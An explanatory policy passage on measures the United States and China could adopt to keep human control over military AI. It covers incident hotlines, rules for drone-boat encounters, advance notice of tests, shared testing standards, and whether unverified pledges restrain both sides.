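Even without inspections, the two governments can agree on conduct that each can observe for itself. Lonergan calls the dialogue and incident channel confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. These measures would not slow either country's AI development or change who is ahead.

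Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) sets out proposals by an American scholar, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese scholar, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, both focus on cyberattacks and nuclear systems. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

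A hotline would let one government explain that a machine had malfunctioned, but a government that had attacked deliberately could give the same explanation. Suppose Chinese officials think an attack by an American drone boat is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. They expect Washington to call after every accident, and to call and falsely claim a malfunction after half of all deliberate attacks. A call would then raise their estimate of the probability that the attack was an accident from 50 to 67 percent. Washington could make its explanation more convincing by pulling back its other drones, because doing so would hinder any second attack it was planning.

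The hotline also helps only if the other side answers. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. An automated exchange of fire could be over in seconds. The hotline would be useful mainly afterwards, when leaders were deciding whether to retaliate, and only if the officers who answered had permission to speak.

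Rules for encounters between the two militaries would help before an incident becomes a crisis. In 2014 the two defence departments agreed on rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015. The international law of the sea requires a warship to have a crew, so it is unclear how far such rules protect a drone boat. New rules could set a minimum distance, require a person to approve any shot at a drone that threatens nobody, and provide for the return of captured equipment, which was at issue in 2016 when China seized an American underwater glider.

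A rule requiring drone boats to slow down at a set distance from each other would give their operators time to decide what to do. Two boats approaching head-on, each at 30 knots, close one nautical mile every minute. If both had to slow down at five nautical miles, their operators would have at least five minutes to contact each other or turn away. At half a nautical mile, they would have about 30 seconds. Each navy could record a breach with its own radar, without seeing any of the other's software.

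Advance notice of tests would reduce the risk that one side mistakes an exercise for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it did warn Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The two countries could extend this practice to tests of large drone swarms. China might refuse to give notice of tests near Taiwan, which it considers its own territory. A false notice could also disguise preparations for an invasion, just as Russia used military exercises to position troops before it attacked Ukraine in 2022.

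Shared testing standards are the least developed of these ideas. Bessent said in November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Weapons would need different tests, such as one measuring how often software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. The governments could agree on the method and keep their results secret. But a better test may help a rival build a better weapon, and safer weapons can encourage commanders to use them more widely.

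Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a worldwide convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. In *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, Yang (2026) reports that Geiss would like Washington and Beijing to consider a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define. A moratorium would restrain the competition itself, so the problem of verifying compliance would apply in full.

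### Whether pledges restrain only the side that keeps them

Critics of unverified promises can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A promise to require human approval for every attack could fail in the same way. If the United States kept the promise and China did not, American drones with jammed radio links would have to wait for approval while Chinese drones attacked.

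In the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. Neither navy needed inspectors, because its own crews could see whether the other side was behaving dangerously. Both also wanted to avoid collisions. The agreement lasted through the rest of the Cold War while both countries kept building warships.

The table compares the main proposals on whether a breach would be visible and what a country would lose by complying alone.

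| Measure | Could the other side see a breach? | Cost of complying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every attack | Rarely | High, especially under jamming |
| Human control of nuclear use | No | Low for leaders who want to make the decision themselves |
| Rules for encounters | Usually | Low in peacetime |
| Notice of tests | Often, by satellite or radar | Some loss of secrecy |
| An incident hotline | Yes, if nobody answers | Very low |
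| Shared testing standards | Only partly | Some loss of secrecy, and possible help to a rival |

The nuclear pledge is believable even though nobody can verify it, because neither president has much reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi has a particular reason to refuse, since he insists on the Party's control over the armed forces. But fear of an American first strike could weaken his reluctance by pushing China towards launching on warning, which would leave its leaders only minutes to check the output of their computers.

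Bessent made a similar argument about Shenzhen when he said that keeping humans involved had "nothing to do with competition". That is true of a decision to start a war, which both leaders want to make themselves, but not of drones that hunt ships beyond the reach of a radio link, because requiring human approval of each target would make many of them useless. Washington and Beijing will therefore find it easiest to agree on human control where autonomous weapons matter least to them.

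Countries can also take some precautions without an agreement. The US Navy could program its drone boats to keep away from crewed Chinese ships in peacetime, and it would benefit from fewer accidents whatever China did. The PLA could do the same.

A government may close a military channel in a crisis even when it has an interest in keeping it open. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks with the United States, including those on safety at sea, and did not resume them for more than a year. Beijing evidently valued the protest more than the contact, although the risk of an accident around Taiwan was unusually high. A government can suspend a meeting or a phone line in protest more easily than it can suspend rules that crews practise every day or that programmers build into a drone boat.
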